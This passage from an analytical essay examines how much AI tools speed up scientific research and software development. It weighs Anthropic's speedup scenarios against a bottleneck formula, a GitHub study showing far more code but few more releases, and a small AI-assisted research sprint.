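| Current AI abilities, widely adopted | Statistics | 2.02 times |
| | Computing | 1.96 times |
| | Chemistry | 1.41 times |
| AI does every non-physical stage | Computing, mathematics, statistics | 15 to 16 times |
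| | Biology, chemistry, materials science | 3 to 4 times |

Anthropic presents these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and nobody has observed gains of this kind. The first three rows assume that scientists use AI widely for whatever it can already do. A single LLM rated those capabilities, so the estimates depend on how accurate its ratings are. The last two rows assume that AI can carry out every step that doesn't require physical work, and that the research budget stays the same. The model behind these scenarios doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, or for the quality of the extra hypotheses.

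The bottleneck formula comes close to reproducing the first scenario. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI takes over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours in that scenario, with a median of 38%. If those hours disappeared, the speedup would be between 1.37 and 2.08 times, almost the same range as in the table, and 1.61 times for the median field. If researchers spent a quarter of the saved hours on checking, and the 38% doesn't already allow for that, the median speedup would fall to 1.40 times.

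The sixteenfold scenario needs much stronger assumptions. The formula gives 16 only if the remaining work is a sixteenth of the original, or two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. In that time, researchers would have to check the AI's results, decide which questions deserve an answer and agree with colleagues on what the results mean. A small error in the estimate also matters a great deal, since the speedup would be eight times if five hours remained instead.

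Laboratory scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so for them the formula gives a maximum of 2.5 times, less than Anthropic's three to four. Anthropic's figure could be higher if laboratories hired technicians with the money they saved or chose projects that need less bench work. But a chemist who runs three times as many experiments needs about three times as many reagents. On a fixed budget, leaving out part of those costs makes the estimates for laboratory sciences too high.

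In OpenAI's survey of scientists, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it helps them finish tasks faster. Liao and colleagues warn in the same paper that faster tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Software is a better test of the bottleneck argument than science, because developers leave a dated record of every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside the developer,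 and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do, which is to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready.

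They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching amount of extra human work, as the bottleneck formula assumes. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which would raise the speedup in the 100-hour project from 1.36 times to only 1.40 times, even if the researcher moved their time to where it was most useful.

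Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have done so at the start of a busy project. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this in several ways, including matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checking that the same method found no false effect for coding tools without AI. A bigger weakness is that a release can contain any number of improvements. If a team with AI puts twice as many features into each version, the number of releases may hardly increase even though users get far more features.

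Usage data partly address that objection. The number of new apps grew in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. These data provide little evidence about improvements to existing apps or about software that companies write for their own use.

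A company could try to force more work through the middle stages by telling its developers to double their pull requests with AI. Some developers might meet the target by splitting their work into smaller requests. If they meet it with requests as large as before, reviewers will have about twice as much code to read, and the company will have to find more reviewing time or accept lighter checks.

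Research has stages like these, from analysis to draft to published paper to a result that other people use. Nobody has measured all of them for scientists, as Demirer and colleagues did for developers. A preprint is most like a pull request, because its author has finished it but nobody else has necessarily read it. If the same pattern holds in research, a 36% rise in preprints would mean a smaller rise in results that anyone builds on. Demirer and colleagues caution that AI is unusually advanced in software, so their figures may not apply to other fields.

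### Twelve researchers and 100 minutes

Teamwork may add another bottleneck, because each member has to absorb what the others' AI tools produce. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a session in which 12 applied AI researchers at one organisation formed three teams of four. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper on how research ideas evolve, and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. A silent observer sat with each team and logged what the team did with the AI's output.

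The researchers found the tools useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans, but had trouble reading and combining all the text the tools produced. One team's most difficult moment was "content consumption and assimilation". Another had to work with a summary that Claude had drafted for one member, which was full of acronyms the others didn't know. Members of the third team sat idle while colleagues chose a dataset, and one wrote that AI multiplied personal work but not team work. About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Afterwards, the teams wanted to share their AI sessions and work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

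The observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one output as it was and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27 (82%). The log doesn't show whether the teams used those 27 outputs without checking them. A researcher may have read an answer and dropped it without saying anything, or the observer may have been too busy to write the decision down.

Sankaran and Banerjee also gave the same research question to an automated system, which wrote a complete draft in the remaining time without human help, so producing a paper was not the hard part. Nobody graded that draft or the teams' papers, and we can't tell from the session which was better or whether any of them was good. The claim that the research didn't work is based on what the participants said about it.

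A field experiment by Farach and colleagues, which Sankaran and Banerjee cite, did grade the results of work by 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Some worked in pairs that talked a task through and then had Copilot write a document from the transcript. These pairs were less likely to finish a document, and those they finished scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale than other participants' documents. Differences in session times and in who dropped out make the cause uncertain, and the task wasn't research. Sankaran and Banerjee also cite an experiment at Procter & Gamble, which found that individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it. For some work, AI may therefore replace part of what a colleague contributes, and a researcher working alone doesn't have to absorb anyone else's output.

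The sprint had no teams working without AI. Four people with 100 minutes to write an empirical paper would probably have struggled to share information and check one another's work even without AI, and participants said they pressed ahead instead of vetting because of the deadline. To measure whether AI made these problems worse or better, and by how much, Sankaran and Banerjee would need to randomly assign teams to work with or without it and have independent experts grade the papers.
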